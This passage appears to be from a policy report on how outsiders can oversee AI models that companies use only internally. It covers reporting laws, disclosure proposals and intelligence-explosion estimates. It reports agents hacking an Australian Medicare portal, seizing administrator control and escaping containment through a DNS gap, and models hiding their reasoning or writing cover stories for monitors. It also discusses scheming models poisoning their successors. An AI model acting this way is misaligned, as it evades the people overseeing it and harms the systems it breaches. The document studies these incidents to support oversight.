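OpenAI determined much of what the investigators could see. It chose the dates for the investigation, which excluded the events in May. How the behaviour arose in training and how well OpenAI responded were also outside the scope. On their first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a much fuller set, and METR revised its findings considerably. OpenAI deserves credit for that, but the episode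 shows how easily an outside account can depend on the first files a company provides.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. METR says it marked every cut that was important to its conclusions. One marked cut concerned how the research model was trained and used. METR was also not asked to establish whether that model might have contributed to later products, for example by generating training data for them. That is perhaps the most important question about the incident for anyone worried about closed-loop development. OpenAI's own report says the company stopped training and running "derivative models" on 25 July, so some models based on the research model already existed, but outsiders do not know what the company had planned for them.

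### The Medicare breach

An earlier incident took longer to become public. On 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending when it hacked into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records or personal information.

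Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of correspondence tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed the breach. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after searching billions of past training and evaluation runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Agency staff saw the message the next day, and the Prime Minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it.

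OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and another 29 to report it. Presumably nobody was watching this particular run among billions, whereas a member of the public who gave a released model the same task might have looked at what the agent was doing. The correspondence gives no sign that Services Australia had spotted the intrusion either. The reporting delay is harder to excuse because OpenAI already knew about the breach. The Australian government was responsible for the last nine days of delay.

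Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reported in September that the total came to nearly three months. In November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable" but described its direct implications as minor, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government now plans to penalise companies that are slow to report such breaches.

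OpenAI told Hugging Face within a day of finding the connection, but took four weeks to tell Australia. This may be because Hugging Face had already announced that it was looking for an attacker, while Services Australia was not looking for one. But the Hugging Face attack was also far more serious, and two cases are too few to establish how a company behaves when nobody is investigating.

### How much outsiders still learn

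All of this information came out, which is an objection to premise 2. Outsiders now know a good deal about models they have never used. Anthropic has disclosed that its models hacked three companies during tests, and it has published a redacted risk report. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major developers. Insiders have talked to reporters such as Mills, who points out that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, so the public learned about those without the models being released.

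Outsiders do learn some of what happens inside the companies, and this information has also had consequences. In September, Amodei cited the Hugging Face incident as one of two reasons to slow the growth of AI capabilities, and urged every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to them. Australia is rewriting its laws.

Some of this information is solid evidence of what a model can do. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years, and any competent mathematician can study the proof without access to the model. An unreleased OpenAI model has helped to solve hundreds of mathematical problems. But a proof is a success that the company selected. It does not show how often the model failed at similar problems, and it is not evidence of how the model behaves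 when it controls a server.

Companies have also published things that embarrass them. OpenAI admitted that its staff let the June test continue, and it included a chart of misbehaviour rising during training. Such admissions are easier to believe than favourable claims. But OpenAI made them after Hugging Face had spoken publicly, and when Fortune was describing significant pressure on OpenAI to explain itself.

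Employees can reveal what their companies would rather keep quiet. Some of Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models had shown signs of hiding their reasoning or writing a false "cover story" for human monitors. This would be an important discovery, and if the models were public, other researchers could try to reproduce it. Because the models are internal, researchers have to decide how far to trust anonymous sources who may each have seen only part of the evidence.

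In each of these cases, the company or one of its employees chose what to disclose, when, and in how much detail. Even METR depended on an invitation. It knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators again, and it acknowledged that this affected some of its decisions about drafting and redactions, though it stands by its conclusions.

Because insiders choose what to disclose, outsiders can infer little when a company reports no fault in an internal model. The model may be fine, but staff may also have missed something, as they did for weeks after the Medicare breach, or decided not to mention it. By contrast, if millions of people use a released model for a year and nobody reports a particular fault, the fault is probably rare. Premise 2 therefore needs narrowing. Outsiders can learn about dangerous behaviour without release, and in 2026 they often did, but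 they lose the ability to check a claim for themselves, repeat an experiment, or estimate how common a problem is.

Hugging Face is the clearest exception to insiders' control over what the public learns, because it could announce that it had been attacked without anyone's permission. But outsiders can report an incident this way only if the damage reaches them and they notice it. A model that quietly spoiled research on its successor would leave no victim outside the company. In a less subtle incident inside OpenAI on 19 July, agents running on another unreleased model seized administrator control of part of the company's research infrastructure. The public knows about it because OpenAI chose to disclose it in its report.

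## What the law requires developers to report about unreleased models

Premise 3 is that neither the law nor voluntary disclosure replaces what outsiders would have learned from a model's release. With voluntary disclosure, insiders choose what to reveal. The law might do better, because California, New York and the European Union now have rules that cover, or may cover, models that are never released.

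Kwon and Casper compared these rules in January 2026, along with a bill before the US Senate, and found three gaps. The frameworks leave it unclear where research ends and regulated use begins. They call for assessments at particular moments, although internal systems change constantly. They also give regulators no independent source of information about what exists inside a company. Kwon and Casper trace these gaps to product regulation, which assumes that a company develops something before selling it and that the danger starts with the sale.

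### Where research ends and deployment begins

A model that writes code for its successor is doing useful work for the company and is also part of a research project. A law that covers deployment but exempts research has to treat this use as either research or deployment.

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act address internal use most directly, in nearly identical terms. Both define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a developer must publish a transparency report only when it releases a model. But both require each large developer to publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risk "resulting from the internal use of its frontier models", including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The framework must also describe how the developer reviews its assessments when it decides to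 "deploy a frontier model or use it extensively internally".

Neither statute defines "extensively". A company could argue that a model used by 30 researchers is not in extensive use, even if those 30 people are designing the next model.

The EU's AI Act applies when someone puts an AI system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use". It exempts systems developed and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", but Kwon and Casper doubt that the exemption covers a company using AI to build its next commercial product.

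It is harder to tell whether the Act's separate duties for general-purpose models apply to unreleased ones. These duties have been in force since August 2025, and a Code of Practice explains how companies that sign it can comply. The duties depend on placing a model on the market, and it is unclear whether a company does this by using its own model. Under Recital 97, a model "should be considered to be placed on the market" once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. An internal coding agent is a model with tools attached, so Kwon and Casper think most internal models in regular use would qualify. They also describe key boundaries of the Act as untested. A company could dispute this reading because a recital guides the interpretation of a law but does not create a duty by itself.

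The Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would require developers to take part in a federal evaluation programme, and would enforce this by banning them from deploying a model if they have not complied. The bill defines deployment as giving access "outside the custody of the developer", so the ban would not affect a company that had no plans to release its model.

### Assessing a system that keeps changing

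Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains every day and gives new tools and jobs. By March it may be far more capable, although no single change looked important. An internal model can also split into several variants that develop separately. There may never be a launch date, because the whole company can come to rely on an experimental model without anyone formally deciding to deploy it.

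SB 53 and RAISE use both deadlines and triggers. Large developers must send the state a summary of their internal-use risk assessments every quarter and review their frameworks every year. They also write their own criteria for when they have modified a model enough to require a new disclosure. If a company builds a new model every four months, a regulator can expect roughly one summary per model.

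The EU's Code relies more on triggers. A signatory must reassess a model when, for example, it gains tools or computing power that could leave the company's earlier safety case "materially undermined". Triggers suit a changing system better than a fixed schedule does, but the company judges whether one has been met. The Senate bill focuses on evaluation before release and adds annual updates to Congress, so it would do the least to track changes in an internal model.

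### The circle

A regulator normally establishes that the law covers an activity, then demands information, checks compliance and penalises breaches. This order does not work for an internal model. Whether the law applies may depend on how much computing power went into the model, what it can do and how staff use it. The company has those facts, and the regulator may have no power to demand them until it has shown that the law applies.

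The Senate bill would let the Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), but officials would have to know which developer to ask. According to Kwon and Casper, a company could run a powerful internal model in breach of the bill for years, and nobody would find out unless an employee reported it or the company released the model.

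New York's law requires large developers to register before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, and to renew every two years. Officials will learn from the register which companies to watch, but not which models those companies have. California has no register. European officials can request further documents, but the most detailed document the Code requires, the Model Report, is due when a developer places a model on the market. For a purely internal model, Kwon and Casper expect the main document to be the company's safety framework, a high-level description of its procedures. If Recital 97 does treat internal use as placing a model on the market, though, the company would seem to have to submit a Model Report as well.

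This circularity matters less for well-known companies than for obscure ones. Californian officials know about OpenAI and Anthropic without a register, and the companies send quarterly summaries without being asked. It is harder for officials to learn about a particular model and check what the company tells them. SB 53 and RAISE require summaries, but not the test results or logs behind them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that, without a systematic way to verify compliance, California will have to rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and its Attorney General's suspicions.

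### Changes since January 2026

California's SB 53 came into force this year, but New York's RAISE Act has not. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 but complained that it lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On 27 March she signed a final version closer to SB 53. The final version takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to write detailed rules, which might clarify what "extensively" means.

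California has started to work on verification with two AI auditing laws, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that one sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations. The other requires a register of AI auditors by 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out the audits the law covers. OpenAI supported both laws, while a software trade association objected that California was setting its own standards before national and international ones were ready. The laws could eventually provide the independent check that Kwon and Casper found missing, but the register may not exist until 2029, so it will help little with models that companies are using now.

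Nine days later, Newsom told state agencies to draft further safety rules. These include a "kill switch" from a bill he had vetoed in 2024, according to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026). In November his office announced the next steps towards mandatory standards. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a study of how California is implementing SB 53, still concluded that the state needed better ways to evaluate models, enough information about serious incidents and a response to recursive self-improvement.

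Congress has not passed the Senate bill. More recent federal proposals are pending too.

### Six months inside the company

Suppose a large AI company has its headquarters in San Francisco and research staff in New York and Dublin. On 1 February 2027, employees in all three offices start using a new model, N. For six months, N writes code for its successor, N+1, generates training data and grades early versions. The company retires N on 31 July without ever having sold it. No reportable incident has occurred.

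| Framework | What the company must do | When the duty begins | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Follow its published framework and summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | The framework applies before "extensive" internal use; summaries are quarterly | The state's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
| New York RAISE Act | Register, publish a framework and send similar summaries | Registration comes before developing or operating a frontier model in New York; summaries are quarterly | The new office in the Department of Financial Services, with the summaries in confidence |
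| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Assess and reduce serious risks throughout the model's life, and perhaps write a Model Report | Arguably when staff in Dublin start using N as part of a working system | The EU's AI Office |
| Senate bill, if passed | Hand over code, training data and weights | When officials ask | The Department of Energy |

California may first learn about N around the end of April, from the first quarterly summary after staff start using it. The second summary would arrive about when the company retires N. Neither has to include the underlying test results. If the company used N only in San Francisco, the EU and New York duties might not apply at all, because each depends on some connection with its territory.

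The public could read the company's framework, which describes its procedures for internal models in general, but would probably learn nothing about N. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required more public disclosure. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for a hearing that September, lists late changes to the bill. One replaced the public disclosure of risk assessments for internal models with confidential summaries.

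If N never has a Model Report of its own, its part in building N+1 may not appear in any report under the European Code, even after N+1 goes on sale. The Code requires a Model Report to describe how the model has been used, including "its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". On its face, this requires N+1's report to cover N+1's work on N+2, but not N's work on N+1.

Incidents have separate reporting deadlines. New York will require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. Both shorten this to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's Code allows between two and 15 days, depending on severity. But late changes to California's SB 53 limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm, which could exclude near misses. Deadlines also don't help while the developer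 doesn't know what has happened, as with the Medicare breach.

Premise 3 therefore holds better for the public than for officials. When OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, no law of this kind existed. A Californian official could now receive a risk summary within three months of a similar model entering internal use. The official would still learn much less than users and researchers do from a release, and would have to trust the developer for most of it.

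### What companies could disclose

One remedy is to specify what a report must contain. According to Charnock and colleagues, SB 53 and the EU's Code don't do this for internal models. The researchers propose requirements in four categories.

| Category | Sample items | What they could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on tests of AI research skill; relation to public models; share of the company's computing power for running models that goes to internal ones | How quickly the company is progressing and which models influence later ones |
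| Usage | Kinds of task; how long the model works without human direction; share of changes to the training process that an expert reviews | How far an error could spread before anyone noticed |
| Safety mitigations | Monitors in use; attempts to fool them; results of tests for misaligned behaviour | Whether the safeguards are likely to work |
| Governance | Prohibited uses; number and seniority of people with access; planned responses to worrying behaviour | Who could misuse the model and who would intervene |

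The proposal applies to any model that does sensitive work inside the company, such as AI research or generating training data, whether or not the public can also use it. This avoids arguments about whether a model is "unreleased", and it covers released models that have wider permissions inside the company.

Charnock and colleagues propose that developers start by reporting four things: which worrying behaviours they monitor and what they would do about them, how their internal models' abilities differ from those of their public ones, what safeguards they use, and how much of the training process human experts review. Developers would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changed significantly. For example, any change that invalidates a developer's previous safety case could trigger an early report. A developer could then keep its report short in an uneventful quarter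 but would have to explain a big jump in capability.

Officials would learn roughly how much better the hypothetical model N was than any model on sale, and what share of the changes to N+1's training a person had checked. That share matters because a mistake or sabotage by N could carry over into N+1.

Chan, Winter and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, are more concerned with the pace of AI research. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (September 2026), they concluded that existing reporting rules either covered internal AI research inadequately or did not specify which indicators to report. They want governments to consider requiring standard reports to officials and outside auditors. These would cover how much of the research AI does, how quickly algorithms are becoming more efficient, whether companies use AI in high-stakes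 research decisions, incidents, and the procedure for giving more staff access to a model.

Some of these figures are already public. Anthropic has reported that AI completed 26 per cent of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March. But companies choose which figures to publish and how to define them, so outsiders have trouble comparing companies.

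Chan and colleagues also want to know how companies divide research spending among people, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI researchers. Economists need this information to estimate the "returns to research effort", or *r*. If AI did all the research, progress would accelerate if *r* were above 1, hold steady at 1, and slow down below 1. The central estimates from historical data for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed the research, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half. The uncertainty is large, and the companies hold much of the data that would reduce it.

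CSET warned that new data might not reconcile experts who start from different assumptions, but still thought better indicators would be valuable. An official may want to know if a company has stopped checking its training code, even without being able to tell whether an intelligence explosion is coming.

### Objections to reporting

Reporting could expose trade secrets. If a company announced that it had moved half its computing power to internal models, rivals might guess that something important was under way and speed up their own work. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing summaries, delaying the release of sensitive details, and giving exact figures only to regulators or trusted assessors. Kwon and Casper note that banking, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals already have ways to combine inspection with confidentiality.

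Protecting trade secrets is a good reason to restrict who sees a report, but it only weakly justifies keeping the information from regulators altogether. SB 53 partly follows this approach. According to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations*, developers may redact trade secrets if they give a justification, and the Office of Emergency Services must not pass such secrets to legislators or the governor. METR's assessment of Anthropic showed that redaction can go too far.

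Security is a stronger reason for caution, because a detailed description of a monitor could help a thief, or even the model, evade it. Charnock and colleagues would let companies publish how they train models to behave well but keep the details of particular detectors confidential. Regulators would then hold valuable secrets and would need secure facilities and expert staff to protect them. But sharing can also improve security. A METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems found several new vulnerabilities.

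Nobody has a good estimate of what reporting on internal models would cost. Charnock and colleagues did not calculate one, but they expect most of the cost to come at the start, when a company has to list its internal models and decide who reports on them. Regular testing would cost more, since some tests of research ability need a lot of computing power. A careful developer should have the list anyway, since OpenAI lost track of a version of its research model in July.

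Companies can also report figures that are accurate but misleading. Suppose a developer makes 1,000 changes to its training process, of which 100 are important. If its staff check only the 900 trivial ones, it can truthfully report that people reviewed 90 per cent of the changes. A regulator could ask for separate figures for important changes, but the company would decide which changes counted as important. Reporting requirements may also discourage a company from looking for problems that it would have to disclose.

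Charnock and colleagues think developers have little incentive to mislead, because a written claim can be held against them later. That risk deters false statements more than flattering ones. Late changes to SB 53 also weakened its deterrent. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted false or misleading statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. Companies that raise billions may worry less about the fine than about the embarrassment of being caught in a false statement.

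The last difficulty is how to avoid regulating every experiment. A graduate student who trains a small model should not have to file quarterly reports, nor should a large company have to write one each time an engineer tries an idea. Kwon and Casper suggest that duties could depend on what a system does, for example whether the company relies on its work, gives it access to sensitive infrastructure or runs it with weaker safeguards. That would match the risk fairly well, but the regulator would have to trust the company's description. A threshold based on the total computing power used to run a model would be easier to check, but it might miss a dangerous model that staff rarely used and cover a harmless one that they used all day. Chan and colleagues would reserve the strictest rules for companies at the frontier of AI research ability or above some meaningful threshold. This would spare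 the student those rules, but the large company would still need to know when an experiment becomes regulated use.

### Staff who report concerns

Employees may be the only people who can say that a quarterly summary is misleading. SB 53 protects some of them against retaliation. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for concerns, with monthly updates on any investigation.

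The protection covers employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A safety researcher would normally qualify, but an infrastructure engineer might not, even one who was the first to notice AI agents using an improvised message board. The late changes to the bill also removed contractors. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised the changes for narrowing eligibility.

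Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection in RAISE, so colleagues doing the same job in New York and San Francisco could have different rights under the two laws. In the EU, Article 87 of the AI Act extends the bloc's general whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of the Act. Those rules are broader in one way, because they also protect people who don't work in safety. But an employee first has to recognise a breach, which is difficult when it is unclear whether the Act covers internal models.

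## Whether outsiders could still intervene in time

Suppose reporting works, and an official in California receives an honest, detailed account of a developer's unreleased models and finds something alarming in it. Premise 4 is that the official would still have less time and fewer opportunities to act than if the company were releasing its models. The company may have replaced the model before the official can respond, or the fault may have spread to later models. There may be few people still involved in development who could object. The company, or a government working with it, may even have become too powerful for anyone to restrain.

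### Generations that pass before anyone acts

One way to measure the delay is to count the generations of models that pass before outsiders act:

generations passed before action = (time to detect + time to decide) / time between generations

Suppose outsiders need 90 days to detect a problem in model N and another 90 to decide what to do. If the company builds a new model every 180 days, it will be replacing N with N+1 when they decide. If it builds one every 45 days, it will already have reached N+4.

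| Time to detect | Time to decide | Time between generations | Generations passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 90 days | 180 days | 1 |
| 90 days | 90 days | 45 days | 4 |
| 90 days | none | 45 days | 2 |
| 15 days | 15 days | 45 days | under 1 |

These figures are illustrative, but 90 days for detection is realistic. After the Medicare breach, 92 days passed before the Australian Prime Minister's office heard about it. Ninety days for a decision is optimistic if it requires a new law. New York's RAISE Act takes effect more than a year after the governor first signed it. In that time, a company with 45-day generations would go through about eight.

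Officials can save time by deciding in advance how to respond. Chan and colleagues expect an intelligence explosion to outpace normal policymaking, so they want governments to prepare measures beforehand and activate them as evidence comes in. A regulator with a plan for when a model crosses some threshold then only needs to learn that one has crossed it. If the regulator relies on quarterly summaries, learning this can still take 90 days, or two generations in the fast case.

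The calculation treats every generation as an equal step, although some will be minor updates. It also assumes that the time to detect a problem stays fixed. Chan and colleagues report that recent generations of models have become harder to oversee, so detection could take longer while development speeds up.

### Fewer people to notice, refuse or report

An AI company needs its staff to cooperate. An engineer can notice a fault, refuse to start a training run, or call a regulator or a journalist. As a closed loop removes people from development, outsiders have fewer employees to warn them or refuse to take part.

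*Losing control of AI is actually the plan* (Piper, 2026) argues that OpenAI and Anthropic intend this. OpenAI has said it is making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In Piper's account, people would end up reading AI-written reports about experiments that AI designed and ran, without enough attention to check them.

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, a day. In one set of research tasks, AI agents used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI's daily output would be equivalent to the work of 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. Even at the low end of 2 million, if the company has 2,000 human researchers, each would have a thousand AI workers to oversee and about 29 seconds for each one in an eight-hour day.

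This estimate assumes that AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's models, and that the company would use all of its capacity for running models on research. The company would check samples and have other models flag suspicious work rather than have people read everything, but people would still have to decide which flags mattered. *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are already investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models did something an outside evaluator would consider problematic. Most are not known to have caused real-world harm.

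*Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, a position paper, also raises concerns about the volume of work people would have to supervise. Chan and colleagues add that people could lose their expertise as well as their opportunities to intervene. Someone who hasn't designed an experiment for two years may struggle to tell whether a model has designed one badly.

More people do not guarantee better oversight, however. OpenAI's staff investigated an alert in June and let the hacking test continue. A company could also keep a human reviewer for each important decision and automate everything else. This would slow development somewhat, which a company racing its rivals may be reluctant to accept.

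### Faults that pass from one model to the next

Suppose a company's model N grades the practice answers of its successor, N+1, and gives slightly higher marks to reports that leave out failed attempts. N+1 learns to leave them out, then grades N+2, which learns the same habit. If outsiders discover the fault after the company has built N+4, withdrawing N would achieve very little. They would need to find out which models N had helped to train, test each one, and perhaps make the company retrain from a version that predates the problem.

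The fault in this example is unintended and might be fairly easy to find, but a deliberate one would be harder to detect. Stix and colleagues worry that a company might unknowingly replace even its safety researchers with a "scheming" model, one that secretly pursues its own goals. That model could then help design the tests meant to catch its successors. Chan and colleagues also warn that misaligned systems could "poison" the development of later ones.

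The evidence that one model can corrupt another is weaker than the evidence that models break out of test environments. Chan and colleagues cite the Hugging Face incident as an example of a breakout, but they give no example of corruption. The worry is based mainly on the fact that models now help train their successors, such as by generating data and grading answers.

Developers can interrupt the process by pretraining a new model from scratch, using graders from different generations, or having people check a sample of the grades. AI may also speed up the safety research that finds such faults. When an OpenAI research model got onto the internet in September, the company decided not to resume training it and planned a new run instead. A company can manage the expense of discarding one model, but it would find it much harder to persuade shareholders to accept discarding four generations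 because the first had a fault, particularly if nobody could prove that the later models had inherited it.

### A lead that weakens the checks on it

Even a timely order may have no effect if the recipient can ignore it. Stix and colleagues suggest that an unnoticed build-up of power could eventually disrupt democratic institutions, gradually or abruptly.

Chan and colleagues extend the argument to governments. They argue that countries, firms and the different arms of a government can restrain one another only while none of them is far better than the rest at planning and acting. A state might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for example in cyberwarfare, and rivals who expected this might strike first. People with secret access to a frontier model might use it to persuade key decision-makers. In the longer run, a leader who could automate the work of the state would need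 fewer officials to go along with a seizure of power.

These outcomes would require a large lead over rivals. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that openly available models were four months behind the best closed ones. That comparison presumably excludes closed models that researchers could not test, so the gap with the best internal models may be larger. A four-month lead is less than one generation if a company builds a new model every six months, but nearly three generations if it builds one every 45 days.

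A company also needs more than research ability to escape control. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that AI might become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it becomes superhuman in general, which would give society more time. Even a generally superhuman system would have to wait for physical experiments and supply chains. For now, developers are still subject to ordinary checks. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) mentions a Senate investigation into the Hugging Face attack. The existing evidence therefore supports treating a company's escape from control as a future danger rather than a present one.

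### Whether progress could run away

How much time outsiders have depends on how fast the loop can run. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who later contributed to Chan and colleagues' paper, asked whether AI that did all the research could keep speeding up its own progress through better software, without more chips. Their answer depends on *r*, the returns to research effort, which measures how many times software quality doubles each time the total research done so far doubles.

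Chan and colleagues derive the condition from a standard equation in the economics of innovation:

growth in software quality = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of the software and E is the amount of research labour. The parameter λ measures how much faster progress becomes when labour increases, and β measures how much harder new ideas are to find as the software improves. Once AI does all the research, E rises in proportion to A, so the percentage growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). This rate keeps rising if λ is greater than β, that is, if *r* = λ/β is greater than 1.

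Using average estimates from three areas of AI research, Chan and colleagues set λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01. The first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months, and each later one takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before, which produces their tenfold acceleration within a year and a half. On these figures, a six-month response would span about 1.4 doublings if it began at the start of the process and about 3.5 if it began nine months later, so an official who always took six months to act would fall further behind.

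The estimates may be too high, because they come from years when computing power was also growing fast, and some of the gains may have depended on that growth. They could also be too low, since most ignore improvements made after pretraining. The equation also cannot hold indefinitely, because it implies infinite progress in a finite time.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to measuring AI labour as a single quantity, because this would imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli separates capability, the share of research tasks AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research it produces on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

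Progress in AI capability and progress in efficiency cannot replace each other. If AI can do half the tasks, people must still do the rest. On Tadepalli's baseline figures, total research effort could then rise to at most about six times what people would manage alone, however efficient AI became. If AI can do more tasks but becomes no more efficient, the company must spread the same chips over more work. Self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires a return above 1 on both capability and efficiency.

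Tadepalli estimates the return on capability using METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete and the lengths of the tasks in METR's test. Each doubling of the task length AI can handle automates about 60 per cent of the work that previously only people could do. After excluding progress that came from more computing power, Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45. The return on efficiency is only 1.07, because efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year while research staff at leading developers have grown about 2.4-fold.

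Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs. Capability improved fast enough in 85 per cent of them and efficiency in 56 per cent. Both conditions held in 49 per cent, so in those runs progress accelerated without more chips or human staff. Tadepalli warns that this does not mean an intelligence explosion has a 49 per cent probability. The percentage depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, and the historical data behind them are too noisy to support a precise forecast.

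The simulations are more useful for showing what to measure. None of the fifth with the slowest growth in efficiency produced self-sustaining acceleration, compared with 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest growth. Existing estimates of that growth differ by a factor of about ten. Developers could help narrow the range by reporting how quickly the cost of running their internal models at the same level of performance is falling.

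Several bottlenecks could slow the loop:

- **Computing power.** Researchers need chips to test ideas as well as to run AI workers. Tadepalli's model leaves out these experiments, a limitation that the paper acknowledges. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone could not cause an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It may be possible to learn enough from small experiments, but nobody knows how far that works.
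- **Training time.** A frontier training run can take three months or more. That makes 45-day generations implausible if each needs a full run of its own and the runs don't overlap. With 90-day generations, the 180-day response in the illustration would span two generations instead of four. Developers might get around this by improving the same model repeatedly in post-training.
- **Tasks that resist automation.** Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that OpenAI's experienced researchers can complete. They also cite work showing that sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could overcome such obstacles in principle. There is little evidence on which tasks will remain difficult.

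Experts read this evidence differently. CSET reports that some observers see the beginning of a feedback loop, while others compare the tools to the spreadsheets that replaced paper. In the interviews by Field and colleagues, academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at frontier developers were.

Premise 4 can be true even if the sceptics are right. Tadepalli's definition holds chips and human staff constant, whereas real companies keep adding both. A company could build a new model every 90 days for years without self-sustaining acceleration, and a government that needed 180 days to act would always be two models behind. Ordinary fast progress is enough to create this problem, though an intelligence explosion would make it much worse.

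### Chips, data centres and courts

Outsiders can also act on the computing power that these systems need. A company can put better software to work almost immediately, but new chips and data centres take years to build. The models run in large buildings that use a lot of electricity, and a government can find those buildings even if it doesn't know what is running inside.

Blocking the sale of new chips would be too slow in an emergency, and the kind of explosion that Eth and Davidson describe needs no new chips. Cutting power to existing chips would be fast, but it could also shut down services that customers depend on. Chan and colleagues propose that governments work with developers and data centre operators on ways to pause particular AI research jobs. This would require knowing which jobs to pause, and the developer is best placed to identify them.

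Governments could also try to slow software progress. In Tadepalli's model, reducing the return on efficiency by about 6 per cent from its baseline would be enough to prevent self-sustaining acceleration. But efficiency improvements are much harder to track than chips, because an improvement may be a few lines of code or an idea in a researcher's head.

Courts can order a company to stop an activity, within days in an emergency. But someone has to bring a case, and the company must have broken a law or be about to break one. A company that uses a powerful internal model and reports it properly may not be breaking any law. Courts can also hinder a slowdown, because competition law generally discourages rivals from agreeing to produce less. TechSpot reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed Amodei's call to slow development, and that this helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit.

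Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that US lawmakers are pushing for AI kill switches. But Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed mechanism could let a government slow down every company except its favourite. Requiring the government to explain each order to a court might prevent some of that abuse, though it would also slow decisions.

Closed-loop development removes some of the points at which outsiders can act, but not all of them. Outsiders lose the release date, which gave them a specific event to prepare for and object to. They keep some physical and legal means of stopping a company, but these work best when officials already know which computing job to stop and have the authority to stop it.

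### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI interrupted its own work twice in 2026. In August, it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning after the Hugging Face attack and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the monitoring rules that followed. Automated tools must alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff must pause the run if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

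On 20 September, an internal research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the filtering of DNS and used it to consult an outside chatbot about a research question. DNS is the system that translates web names into numerical addresses. According to TechSpot, the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. Under the August rules, it should have ended about two hours sooner. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, concluded that the security upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had been insufficient.

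OpenAI suspended the training and evaluation of its most capable models, and their use with tools, until 1 October. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reported that frontier training now takes place without live internet access and that a central system can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

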